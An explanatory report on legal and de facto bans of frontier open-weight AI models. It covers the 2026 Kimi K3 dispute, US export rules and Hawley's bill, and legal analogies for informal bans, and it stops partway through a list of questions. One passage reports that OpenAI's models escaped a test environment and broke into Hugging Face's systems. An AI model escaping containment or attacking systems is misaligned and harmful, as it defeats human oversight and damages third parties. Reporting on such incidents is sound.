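# De Facto and De Jure Bans on Frontier Open-Weight AI Models

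## Open-weight release and the 2026 dispute over banning it

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and others use it through a hosted service such as ChatGPT. Some officials and researchers fear that publishing the weights of the most capable models gives dangerous abilities to anyone who wants them. A state that shares this fear can impose a de jure ban, which makes publication illegal and punishable, or a de facto ban, which leaves publication legal but uses conditions, delays or threats to make it practically impossible. The subject became a public dispute in July 2026, after a Chinese company released a model called Kimi K3.

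### What a person who downloads weights can do

Weights are the numbers a language model uses to calculate what comes next in a piece of text. Training adjusts them until the model predicts well, which takes a long time and is expensive. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, points out that anyone who obtains the weights has the model without needing the resources to develop it.

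Anyone with a copy of the model can run it on machines they choose, without an account and without the developer having a record of their use. They can also fine-tune it, training it a little further on new data to change its behaviour, at far lower cost than the original training. A customer of a hosted service can do much less, because the developer runs the model and can screen and log requests and answers, close the account, or replace the model overnight. If a developer offers fine-tuning of a closed model, it sets the terms and can supervise the work.

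Size limits who can use a download. The files of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, take up about 1.56 terabytes and need a server with around eight of Nvidia's data-centre processors, according to the Vietnamese business site CafeF, in *AI mở Trung Quốc đã đuổi kịp Mỹ chưa?* (Has China's open AI caught up with America?). Most people who want such a model will therefore rent machines or go to a company that hosts it. The barrier falls with time, though: Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, which gathers that research organisation's work on the subject, carries a finding from 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year or less. (A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability of its time.)

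An open-weight model is less open than an open-source one. Most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and some of the code, so outsiders can change the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch. Many also attach licence terms, which are hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's open models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence expressly prohibited it.

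Kimi K3 was deployed as a hosted service eleven days before its weights were released for download, and nearly all of the argument about banning it took place during those eleven days.

### What the developer gives up

Later arguments about open weights rest on three facts: nobody can recall a release, the developer cannot monitor how people use it, and anyone who holds the weights can alter the safeguards, the measures in or around a model meant to stop harmful use. Each of these facts has limits, and closed models have a weaker version of each problem.

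Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight models come with "no undo button". A developer can delete its own download page, but people who already have the weights can keep and share them. Theft of a closed model's weights is also irreversible, and the thief is unlikely to announce it. But the developer of a closed model has a chance of preventing the theft, and can still withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous as long as the weights have not leaked.

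CSET notes that developers of open models cannot oversee how people use or fine-tune them, so any transparency has to come from users, and malicious users will not provide it. However, a company that hosts an open model for customers can log their requests and close their accounts, just as the developer of a closed model can. Only users who run the model on their own hardware avoid both. Developers of closed models can see their customers' requests but may not understand what they are for. For example, some customers use distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one, to copy closed models imperfectly without access to their weights. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told PBS, for *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models*, that picking out unauthorised distillation from legitimate requests would be like "looking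 for needles in an enormous haystack".

Some safeguards sit outside the model, such as a filter that checks each request, and anyone who runs the weights privately can leave them out. Others are trained into the weights, most importantly the tendency to decline harmful requests. Fine-tuning can weaken this tendency cheaply, and Özcan and colleagues cite research in which users did so by accident while adapting a model for a harmless purpose. Researchers are still studying how far developers can make safeguards resist removal. Closed models are also vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get past the safeguards. When the developer of a closed model learns of a weakness, it can fix the model for every user, whereas a fixed version of an open model reaches only the people who choose to download it.

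### Who publishes the strongest open models, and how far they trail

Chinese companies lead in open-weight models. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) described the category in July as "currently dominated by China", and this was still true at the end of the year. The Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), an article in the state-run People's Daily, calls it the world's largest open model by number of parameters. Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent also publish weights. Outside China, the French company Mistral released the weights of its Large 4 in the same week as Moonshot, as PYMNTS reported in *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. OpenAI, Google and Nvidia have also released open models alongside their other business.

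The most careful estimate of how far open-weight models trail the closed frontier comes from Epoch AI, which in May 2026 put the average lag at four months. Epoch combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag is the time elapsed since that date. To test significance, Epoch resampled its benchmark results many times and treated the open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples.

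That is a lenient test. When Epoch required the open model's central score to be the higher one, the lag grew to six months. The average gap was 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11, which Epoch compares to the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, two OpenAI models released more than eight months apart. "Four months" is therefore best read as the shortest defensible figure for that period. Epoch gives two reasons why even its method may understate the gap. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public tests, and closed laboratories sometimes hold back their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

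Open models also lag in offensive cyber skills, which worry governments most immediately. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, the strongest open model it had tested, trailed the frontier by 4 to 7 months. In October, Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, was 6 to 7 months behind.

Epoch's data end before the release of Kimi K3. A newer comparison by the engineer Sebastian Raschka gives shorter release-day lags of 95 days for K3 and 64 for K3.1 Pro, according to a Japanese summary, Head Topics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* (How do open-source AI models led by Chinese companies compare with proprietary ones?). By 3 December, K3.1 Pro's lag had grown to 93 days because four weeks had passed without a better open model. Epoch's average includes such waiting periods, which accounts for some of the difference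 from Raschka's figures. Both estimates are well under a year, so a government that restricts only closed models should expect similar abilities to be downloadable within months.

### July 2026

Moonshot deployed Kimi K3 on 16 July, though some accounts date the unveiling to the 17th, and promised to release the weights by the 27th. Within three days, demand exceeded the company's computing capacity and it stopped taking new subscribers. Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, saw this as a practical reason to release the weights, since other companies could then run the model for users Moonshot could not serve. K3 scored close to the best American models on several benchmarks, at a much lower price. But a joint British and American government evaluation, published on 23 July, found its cyber abilities significantly below those of other frontier models.

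The first report that Washington might act came on 20 July. Axios, in *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), wrote that parts of the administration had previously tried to impose "de facto bans" on foreign open models, that officials wary of regulation had blocked those efforts, and that K3 was reviving them. Two days later Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable, a closed model made by the American company Anthropic. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and trade blacklisting for Chinese firms whose distillation amounts to theft. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions*, Moonshot had denied distillation the day before, and several researchers doubted that enough time had passed between Fable's public debut and K3's completion for copying on the alleged scale.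 Kratsios did not condemn openness itself, and Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) quotes him praising legitimate distillation as vital to "this open innovation ecosystem".

The industry responded on 24 July, when Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang posted a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Microsoft also published. It had 25 signatories at first and 235 by 2 August. The signatories argue that open weights spread access to AI beyond those who can pay frontier prices, keep suppliers in competition, and protect customers from dependence on one provider. They concede that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but they disagree that prohibition is the right response. They say that defenders against AI-assisted attacks need models as capable as the attackers', and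 that closed models can also "be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". They ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and to address unlawful distillation through targeted rules.

A recent incident supported the safety half of that case. On 21 July OpenAI had disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, the main public repository for open models. Hugging Face said that it used an open Chinese model to help contain the attack because the safeguards on leading American closed models blocked its forensic data. This is a good example of openness helping a defender, but it does not show that openness generally helps defenders more than attackers. The letter's comparison with open-source software also has a weakness. Outsiders can find faults in an open model as they do in open code, but fixing the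 model does not stop an attacker from using an old copy.

Many of the signatories had money at stake. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) observed that Nvidia sells the chips on which open models run and that companies such as Replit, which build on other firms' models, want cheaper ones. OpenAI's signature was odd because on 22 July *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (Axios, 2026) had described the company as warning policymakers about powerful open weights. OpenAI signed within days, as did Google. Anthropic was then the only frontier laboratory that had declined to sign.

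Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on the company's website on 27 July, the day Moonshot released K3's weights. He wrote that "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese open models would do nothing about misuse, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He acknowledged that such a ban would shield American AI companies from competition, but said this had never been his aim. He asked instead for tighter chip controls, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

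Amodei and the signatories agreed about access and competition but disagreed about safety. He thought it at least as likely that open weights make safeguards harder to develop and help attackers more than defenders. For example, a capable model might help someone turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon quickly and with widely available materials, while a defence would take years to put in place.

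By early August almost no one prominent was publicly defending a ban. The White House had left open models out of its new framework for frontier AI, and the administration had backed away from sanctions and trade bans for the time being, according to New York Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. The sources who spoke to Axios in July had not expected an outright ban. One of them described something "slower and more durable", made up of procurement rules, blacklisting threats and public pressure on American companies that use Chinese models. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, described the method in a remark quoted in The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*: "You just create enough regulatory risk that every regulated enterprise backs off." Such measures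 might have the effect of a ban without being called one. Advocates of open models also feared that a crackdown on distillation would affect models whose developers had copied nobody.

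## What a de jure ban on releasing weights would be

A de jure ban explicitly forbids an act, and its text should specify whom it binds, what act it forbids, which models it covers, what legal authority it rests on, and what the penalty is for breaking it. In July 2026, most of the talk in Washington about banning Chinese models did not specify these details. In an essay for the Atlantic Council, a think tank, JP Schnapper-Casteras, general counsel of a venture capital firm that invests in AI, asked how such a ban would apply to an American company running a Chinese model on its own servers, to a Chinese model that an American start-up had improved, and to a derivative hosted in Europe.

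### Six acts a state could forbid

A "ban on open weights" can mean at least six prohibitions, and each one stops different people.

| Forbidden act | Whom the ban stops | Whom it leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Developers within the state's reach who would publish weights | Foreign developers, and everyone who already has a copy |
| Import | People who bring foreign weights into the country | Domestic developers, and people whose copy is already in the country |
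| Hosting | Companies that run the model for customers or store its files for download | People with their own hardware, and hosts abroad |
| Commercial use | Businesses that build products on the model | Hobbyists, academics and anyone working outside the law |
| Government use | Public agencies, and their contractors if the rule extends to them | Private users |
| Possession | Anyone in the country who keeps a copy | People abroad |

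Only the first of these is a ban on release. The other five leave the weights public but limit who may lawfully obtain or use them.

A ban on commercial use would mainly affect businesses that obey the law, which was Dario Amodei's objection to keeping Chinese models from American companies. Start-ups would be affected most. The accelerator Y Combinator surveyed founders in its network, and nearly half of those who answered used open-weight models in their products, according to a letter of 22 July that the Atlantic Council essay cites. Y Combinator was campaigning against restrictions at the time, and its founders are not typical of American business. Limits on government use are much milder. Schnapper-Casteras opposes a ban but accepts that the federal government has broad discretion not to buy particular AI products.

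A hosting ban is stronger than it looks, because few people own the hardware to run the largest open models themselves. A possession ban is the only one of the six that would make it illegal merely to keep weights already downloaded, and the authorities would have to search private computers to enforce it.

### Prohibition, licence and conditional permission

A state can also forbid the same act more or less strictly. Under an absolute prohibition, nobody may do it. A licence requirement forbids the act unless an authority has given permission, so a developer who applies and hears nothing must keep waiting. A conditional permission lets anyone who meets stated conditions, such as filing a test report, go ahead without approval.

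A licence requirement for publishing weights is a de jure ban on unlicensed release. How much it restricts release depends on how the authority handles applications. If officials approve nearly all of them within a week, the rule only delays release briefly, but if they refuse every one, it is a prohibition. The law's text could be identical in both cases, so it shows that a ban exists but not how severe it is. A conditional permission can also amount to a prohibition if no developer can meet the condition.

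### What Senator Hawley's bill would have forbidden

On 29 January 2025, Senator Josh Hawley introduced the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*, which contained a broad ban. The Senate referred the bill to the Judiciary Committee, and it has not become law. His office presented it as a response to DeepSeek, the low-cost Chinese model that had just driven down American technology stocks.

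From 180 days after enactment, the bill would bar anyone from importing into the United States any AI "technology or intellectual property" developed or produced in China, or exporting such technology to China. Americans could not conduct AI research or development in China or with a Chinese company, university or government body, or transfer information about AI research to or from them. From one year after enactment, Americans could not knowingly invest in or lend to Chinese companies that work on AI and also assist the Chinese military, surveillance or human rights abuses.

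The import and export clauses apply to technology based on its origin and destination, regardless of its capability, so a frontier model and a simple chess program from Shenzhen would have had the same legal status. The definition of AI covers any "system, software, or process that uses computation" to make or aid decisions, which on a literal reading includes a spreadsheet.

The bill would punish wilful import or export with the criminal penalties of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which reach 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million. An organisation that broke the research rules would face a fine of up to $100 million and lose its federal contracts, grants and licences, and an individual would face a fine of up to $1 million. The prohibitions look absolute, but the clause on civil penalties mentions violations of a "license", so the Commerce Department might have created a licensing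 route in its regulations.

If the bill had been in force when Moonshot released Kimi K3, an American who downloaded the weights from a server in China would probably have been importing Chinese technology. A colleague who then copied the files from that American's computer would not have imported anything. The bill has no clause against merely possessing, using or hosting a model, so a company that had obtained an earlier Chinese model before the 180 days ran out could have kept using it. The bill also has no clause on derivatives. If an American start-up had improved a Chinese model, the result would have been partly Chinese and partly American work, and the words "developed or produced" do not settle whether it would count as Chinese.

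The bill also does not explicitly forbid Americans to publish weights at home, but its export clause might have done so by accident. People in China can use a public download page, so an American developer who posted weights on one could have been exporting AI technology to China. The bill takes its definition of "export" from the 2018 Act and makes no exception for published material. Commerce could have added an exception by regulation, but without one, a bill aimed at Chinese technology would have put American open releases at risk too.

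### The exclusion for published information

Existing export law contains such an exception. According to GAO, the audit office of Congress, the 2018 Act authorises the President to regulate exports of technology, mainly through the Commerce Department. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which require licences only for items "subject to" them. A lawyer therefore has to determine whether an item is subject to the regulations before considering any particular destination.

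The Export Administration Regulations generally do not cover published material. In the text in force on 13 August 2026, eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* counts unclassified technology or software as published once it has been made available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", for example by posting it on a website open to the public. Downloadable weights would normally qualify, but they might not if the developer's licence barred users from passing the files on.

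The section has two exceptions. Published encryption software remains controlled unless its source code meets criteria set elsewhere in the regulations, which is an example of a conditional permission. Files for making a firearm also remain controlled if someone posts them online in a format ready for a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool. Neither exception mentions model weights, but the firearms exception is a useful precedent for anyone who wants to control them. It covers a digital file that the government considers dangerous because a machine can turn it directly into a weapon.

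The exclusion also does not give anyone a right to publish. An official question-and-answer supplement in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) dealt with a scientist whose Department of Energy grant required clearance before publication. Publishing without clearance would not have brought the paper under the export regulations, but the scientist could still have faced administrative, civil or criminal sanctions under other laws. Congress could likewise forbid the release of weights in a separate statute without changing the export exclusion.

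### The January 2025 rule on closed weights

In its last days, the Biden administration extended export controls to model weights for the first time and deliberately excluded published weights. The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or AI Diffusion Rule, dealt mostly with chips, but it also created a control, 4E091, on what BIS called "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models".

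The control applied to models trained with 10^26 or more operations, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. An operation is a single arithmetic step, and the total used in training is a rough proxy for capability. Developers needed a licence to send the weights of such a model to a broad set of countries. According to the copy of the rule in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), companies headquartered in a list of favoured countries could receive weights without a licence. They could also store the weights in some countries off the list, but not in China or any other country under an American arms embargo. Storage outside the favoured countries had to meet detailed security standards, including dedicated devices and limits on how fast data could leave through any interface. If someone could extract the weights through an interface in six months or less, the operator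 had to narrow and secure that interface.

BIS also claimed authority over weights made abroad. The rule covered a closed model above the threshold if its developer had trained it on advanced chips subject to American export law. It also covered fine-tuned or compressed versions of foreign-made weights.

None of this applied to open weights. The data-centre guidelines in the rule end with an "Exemption for Intentional Publication", which covers weights, data and code. Open releases also loosened the controls on closed models. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that the rule did not cover any model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published one. If a developer had published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, closed models below that figure would no longer have been controlled. The reasoning was presumably that guarding a closed model achieves little when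 anyone can download a stronger one. The provision also meant that a foreign laboratory could weaken American controls on American companies by publishing a model.

The rule never took practical effect. Commerce announced its rescission on 12 May 2025, three days before exporters had to comply with most of it. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that the department's export chief, Jeffery Kessler, told officials not to enforce it. Formal repeal requires another regulation. BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and had withdrawn it by 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). GAO then issued a decision on the 2025 announcement. The law firm Pillsbury concluded from it that the rule was still formally in effect, and warned exporters about a five-year limitation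 period in case enforcement resumed. Another law firm, Miller & Chevalier, reported that in mid-2026 BIS was planning to rescind the rule formally by 30 September, the end of the fiscal year.

The unfinished repeal makes little difference for open weights, because the rule exempts published weights and the general exclusion for published software applies with or without the rule.

### Why an export licence does not fit publication

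An export licence normally covers a particular item going to a particular place. Commerce can license an American laboratory to send closed weights to Japan and refuse a licence to send them to China. It cannot separate destinations this way when weights are published, because everyone uses the same download page. A developer could block Chinese internet addresses, but someone in Japan could repost the files. If the developer forbade reposting, the weights might no longer count as published.

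A licence to publish would therefore allow export of the weights to every country, including those for which Commerce would normally refuse a licence. Officials could only approve or block the release worldwide. Blocking it would turn the export rule into a domestic publishing ban, because Americans would also lose access to the public files, even though giving a file to an American at home is not an export.

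Once weights are published, the exclusion generally removes them from the regulations. As a result, under the January 2025 rule, a developer with a closed model above the threshold might have needed a licence to send its weights to one company in an unlisted country, but not to publish them for anyone to download.

Excluding published information is sensible in that requiring a licence to export something anyone can download protects nothing. That reasoning fits later copies much better than the first, but the exclusion doesn't distinguish between them. Its wording also doesn't depend on who made the material public. If a thief posted a closed model's weights online and others shared them freely, the weights would arguably count as published, although the theft would still be a crime.

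BIS could add an exception for model weights, as it has for firearm files, so that weights above some threshold stay subject to export law after being posted. A developer would then need permission for every controlled destination, and so in practice would need permission to publish at all. That would be a de jure ban on unlicensed release, and it might not need a new Act of Congress. It would face a constitutional challenge, because it is unclear whether weights are speech (Vagle, 2026, *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*).

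Developers can restrict access by customer more easily for hosted models than for open weights, but restricting hosted models this way is not always practical. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department required a licence for any foreign person's access to two Anthropic models. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

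### Whether any country now forbids release

Developers in China and France were still publishing the weights of their strongest models in November 2026, when Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mistral's Large 4 came out. American companies publish open models too, and the export regulations in force in August excluded published software. Large companies would be unlikely to release the weights of their main products if a general ban applied to them. *Where the Weight Lies* (2026), by Meyers and two co-authors, appeared on 4 November and still treated a ban as hypothetical, discussing what one would look like and whether anyone could implement it.

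This is good evidence that the United States, China and France had no general ban as of early November 2026. It is weaker evidence about narrower rules, such as a ban on releasing models built for military use, and it doesn't show what the law is in countries where nobody publishes frontier models.

China is the most important case because its companies lead in open weights, and its government has so far promoted release. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) describes open models as central to Chinese industrial strategy, but notes that recent policy documents also stress managing growing risks. By September, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*, Xi Jinping had encouraged open source without conditions, but the planning ministry had tied sharing to compliance systems, and the national standards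 body had begun drafting rules on how developers release open models and how others reuse them. Those rules could amount to technical advice, conditional permission or something stricter, depending on their final wording and legal force. The government has a reason to be cautious about restricting release further, because publication lets Chinese models spread abroad without an export licence.

### What a ban could enforce once copies exist abroad

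A release ban is easiest to enforce before the first download. Until then, only one developer has the weights, and a government with power over that developer can threaten fines or prison. Afterwards, the government can still punish the developer, which may deter the next release, but it cannot recover the files. Khawam concludes that export controls can still work against the risks of open models, but only at the right chokepoints.

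Once copies are in circulation, a government can act only against people and companies within its borders. It can order domestic repositories to take the files down, order domestic cloud companies to stop running the model, and fine businesses that use it. Someone who downloads the files from a foreign mirror and runs them on private hardware is much harder to find, and customs officers can't intercept a file that arrives over the internet. Like a ban on commercial use, these measures would mostly restrain law-abiding users. They make more sense if the danger comes from the model itself, for example from a hidden flaw that exposes its users' data.

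Models derived from Chinese ones add to the difficulty. In March 2026 the Japanese company Rakuten launched Rakuten AI 3.0, which had some government funding, as the country's largest model, and it turned out to be built on DeepSeek V3. Outsiders could tell from its configuration files, according to Homeland Security News Wire, but a developer could presumably alter those to hide a model's origin. Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, is built on Alibaba's Qwen. An American ban that covered only models published by Chinese companies would leave both available. If it covered every descendant of a Chinese model, it would block products from friendly countries, and American businesses would have to trace the ancestry of any model they bought. The January 2025 rule did cover fine-tuned versions of foreign-made closed weights, but far fewer people can modify a closed model than an open one.

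A national ban also has limited power over foreign developers. The United States could claim authority over weights trained abroad on American-controlled chips, as it did for closed models in January 2025. But it would still need leverage to make a company in Beijing comply, such as control over access to chips, American customers or the financial system. A ban that bound only American developers would not have prevented the release of Kimi K3.

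A late ban would still be of some use. Models already released do not improve unless someone trains them further, so they would fall steadily behind the frontier, and defenders would have time to prepare for the abilities those models already had. The ban's effect would depend on whether developers elsewhere kept releasing weights, since a single strong release from a country outside the ban would close much of the gap.

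## What makes a restriction a de facto ban

A de jure ban is written into the law, but anyone alleging a de facto ban has to show what happens to people who try to do something that is still legal. Courts and trade tribunals have considered such claims, or similar ones, about crops, drugs, clinics and land. They were answering different legal questions and rarely used the word "ban", but their reasoning helps distinguish a rule that makes an act harder from one that prevents it in practice.

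### Approvals that never arrive

In the late 1990s, companies needed approval to sell genetically modified crops in the European Communities (EC), the EU's legal predecessor. According to the US Trade Representative's *Executive Summary of the First Submission of the United States* (2004), the EC approved more than ten such products up to October 1998 and then suspended the procedure. The EC did not announce the suspension in any law. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in May 2003, and the EC categorically denied that any moratorium existed.

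A WTO panel disagreed in 2006, finding a "general de facto moratorium" on biotech approvals between June 1999 and August 2003, according to the summary in USTR's *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*. The moratorium was general because it applied to every pending application, and de facto because nobody had formally adopted it, according to InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental law. A group of five member states, the European Commission or both had prevented approvals through action or inaction.

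The moratorium's dates are uncertain because it had no text. The complainants put its start eight months earlier than the panel did, and August 2003 is only the month when the WTO set up the panel. The panel told the EC to correct the moratorium "if, and to the extent that, that measure has not already ceased to exist", according to an account on the website of the campaign network Our World Is Not for Sale. Applicants can tell that an informal ban has ended only when approvals start to arrive, whereas the repeal of a statute has a known date.

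The panel then had to decide whether the delays were lawful. The WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health requires governments to complete approval procedures "without undue delay", which the panel took to mean without "unjustifiable loss of time". *WTO Panel Report on the "EC–Biotech" Case* (Oliva and Zarrilli, 2007), a paper for the UN's trade and development body, explains that the panel cared more about the reason for a delay than its length. A regulator could take the time it reasonably needed to check a product against its existing requirements. The panel found undue delay for 24 of the 27 products at issue, but it found insufficient proof of undue delay for a modified potato whose application had been pending for more than seven years.

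The panel rejected two justifications for the general moratorium. The first was that existing EC law was inadequate and better rules on labelling and traceability were coming. The panel answered that rules not yet adopted were not requirements, and that the EC could have attached similar conditions to individual approvals. The second was that the science was still developing and called for caution. The panel accepted caution within limits, because unlimited caution would "swallow the discipline", and held that gaps in the science did not prevent a regulator from reaching a decision. It did not rule on whether the crops were safe, and several of the complainants' other claims failed.

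The ruling took more than three years from the first complaint, and the parties then kept extending the compliance deadline for years. Some applicants waited much longer. EUbusiness' *EU policies on the cultivation and imports of GMOs* (2013) reports that in September 2013 the EU's General Court found that the Commission had failed to act on a 2001 application to grow a modified crop. A legal remedy for delay can therefore come too late to help the delayed product.

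### A tax that was dangerous to pay

The Marihuana Tax Act of 1937 taxed transfers of marijuana rather than forbidding Americans to buy it. The tax was $1 per ounce if the buyer had registered with the tax authorities and $100 per ounce if not. Importers, doctors, researchers and others who dealt in the drug had to register, so they qualified for the lower rate. Any other buyer had to fill in an order form naming both parties and the quantity, and pay the $100-per-ounce tax in advance. The tax authorities kept a copy of the form, which state and local police could inspect.

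By 1965, possessing marijuana was apparently a crime in all 50 states, with exceptions mainly for people who could register or did not need the form. An unregistered buyer who obeyed the federal tax law would therefore have given the police evidence of a state crime. In December of that year, customs officers in Texas found marijuana in the car of Timothy Leary, a psychologist, and a jury convicted him on charges that included transporting it without having paid the tax. In *Leary v. United States* (1969), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that conviction because the constitutional privilege against self-incrimination was a complete defence.

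The government defended the conviction by arguing that, under the Act's regulations, officials would have refused to give an unregistered person the form. On that reading, Leary could not have bought marijuana legally, and so could not have incriminated himself by applying. The Court rejected this argument, concluding from the text and history of the Act that Congress had wanted such transfers "taxed, not forbidden". The Act was therefore not a de jure ban. But the government also conceded that apparently no unregistered person had ever tried to pay the tax in advance. Later in 1969, in *Minor v. United States*, the Court saw "no real possibility" that buyers would use the form, partly because of the tax and the illegality of the purchase.

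The legislative history in the *Leary* opinion also shows that Congress chose a tax because it doubted that a direct measure would survive in court. The Treasury's witness told the House committee that an earlier narcotics law had limited purchases to registered people, and that the new bill let anyone buy at a high price to avoid a constitutional challenge. According to the committee reports, the aim was to make it "extremely difficult" to acquire marijuana for illicit use.

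Whether the Act was a ban depends on whom it applied to. A registered doctor had to complete some paperwork and pay a tax of $1 per ounce, while an unregistered buyer had no safe way to comply.

### Counting who is left

In 2013 Texas passed a law, House Bill 2, that left abortion legal but set two new requirements for clinics. Their doctors had to have admitting privileges at a hospital within 30 miles, and the clinics had to meet the building and equipment standards of surgical centres. The U.S. Supreme Court's decision on these rules, *Whole Woman's Health v. Hellerstedt* (2016), contains unusually detailed figures on how they affected people.

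Texas had more than 40 licensed clinics before the law. The number fell by almost half around the time the hospital requirement took effect, and the trial court found that only seven or eight would remain under the surgical-centre requirement. Upgrading an existing clinic to meet that standard would most likely cost more than $1.5 million, and building a new one more than $3 million. Some clinics could not comply because their sites were too small. The number of women of reproductive age living more than 200 miles from a clinic had already risen from 10,000 to 290,000, and would reach 750,000 under the surgical-centre requirement.

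The Court struck down the Texas law even though a few clinics could comply, because those clinics could not have met the demand from patients who had relied on the others. Each would have had to perform about five times as many abortions as before to handle the state's 60,000 to 72,000 a year, and Texas offered no evidence that they could expand.

The legal test came from the 1992 case *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Abortion and Whole Woman's Health v. Hellerstedt*. The test was whether a law's "purpose or effect" was to place a substantial obstacle in a woman's path. In 2016, the majority weighed the obstacles against the medical benefits, found few if any benefits, and struck down both requirements. Justice Thomas objected in dissent that this made the test much stricter than the Court had intended in *Casey*. Justice Alito, also dissenting,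 did not think the clinic statistics justified striking down the whole law. His doubt is relevant to any argument from numbers, because a clinic may close just after a law takes effect for another reason, such as a doctor's retirement.

The test is no longer part of American abortion law, because the Supreme Court overruled *Casey* in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022) and held that the Constitution does not protect a right to abortion. But the trial court's way of measuring a restriction is still useful. The court counted providers before and after the restriction, estimated what compliance would cost, and checked whether the remaining providers could replace the ones that were lost.

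### Loss of all use, and prohibitive prices

David Lucas bought two lots on a South Carolina barrier island in 1986, intending to build houses. Two years later the state barred any permanent habitable structure there. Lucas did not dispute that the state could impose this explicit ban on building. He argued that the ban had in effect taken his property, although he still held the title, and that the state therefore owed him compensation. The trial court found that the ban had made the lots "valueless" and awarded him more than $1.2 million, but the state's supreme court reversed.

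In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a state must compensate a landowner if a regulation removes all "economically viable use" of the land, however good the state's reasons, unless existing property or nuisance law already prohibited the owner's intended use. The Court sent the case back for the state courts to consider that exception. An amendment passed during the litigation might have let Lucas, the landowner, apply for a special permit, but it did not cancel his claim for the period before the amendment.

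*Lucas* covers only total loss. An owner who keeps some valuable use of the land faces a less predictable inquiry. The Court quoted an older maxim that a regulation becomes a taking if it "goes too far", and admitted that the decision it came from gave little insight into when that happens. Much depends on how the loss is defined. A developer that cannot publish a model's weights may still earn money by hosting the model, even though it has lost all ability to release it. Whether a restriction bans release therefore has to be judged by its effect on release, even if the developer can still use the model in other ways.

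Prices can also make a legal act impractical. Paying a tariff, unlike paying Leary's tax, does not expose a car importer to prison, but the tariff may make the car too expensive to sell. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) says that "punitive U.S. tariffs on Chinese EVs amount to a de facto ban." The commentary opposes restrictions on Chinese AI models and uses the EV example as a warning, but it gives no tariff rate or sales figures to support the description.

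A charge becomes a de facto ban only when it exceeds what the act is worth to the people who want to do it. For a time, the EC charged most foreign banana suppliers €75 per tonne within an annual quota and €680 per tonne outside it. The *Commentary on the Appellate Body Report in EC–Bananas III (Article 21.5)* calls the higher rate "virtually prohibitive". An importer could lawfully bring in an extra tonne, but would need to sell it for at least €680 more than it cost to buy and ship. The same charge on a tonne of saffron would hardly be noticeable, because saffron is worth far more than bananas.

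### Five questions to ask of a restriction

These cases suggest five questions about any measure that makes it harder to publish model weights. The set is this report's own, and no court applies the five together. They can be applied to measures such as legal duties that a developer cannot perform after publishing the weights, licence letters, voluntary reviews and pressure on users.

1. Can anyone comply and still publish? A rule that a developer must be able to recall every copy would leave publication legal in name, but nobody could obey it after the first download. One real example of a developer who complied and published is better evidence than any reading of the text.

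2. What share of would-be publishers does the measure stop? The count should include only developers who would have published without it, since many keep their weights closed for commercial reasons. It also matters which ones stop. If nine small laboratories give up and the tenth publishes a model that serves the same users, those users lose little.

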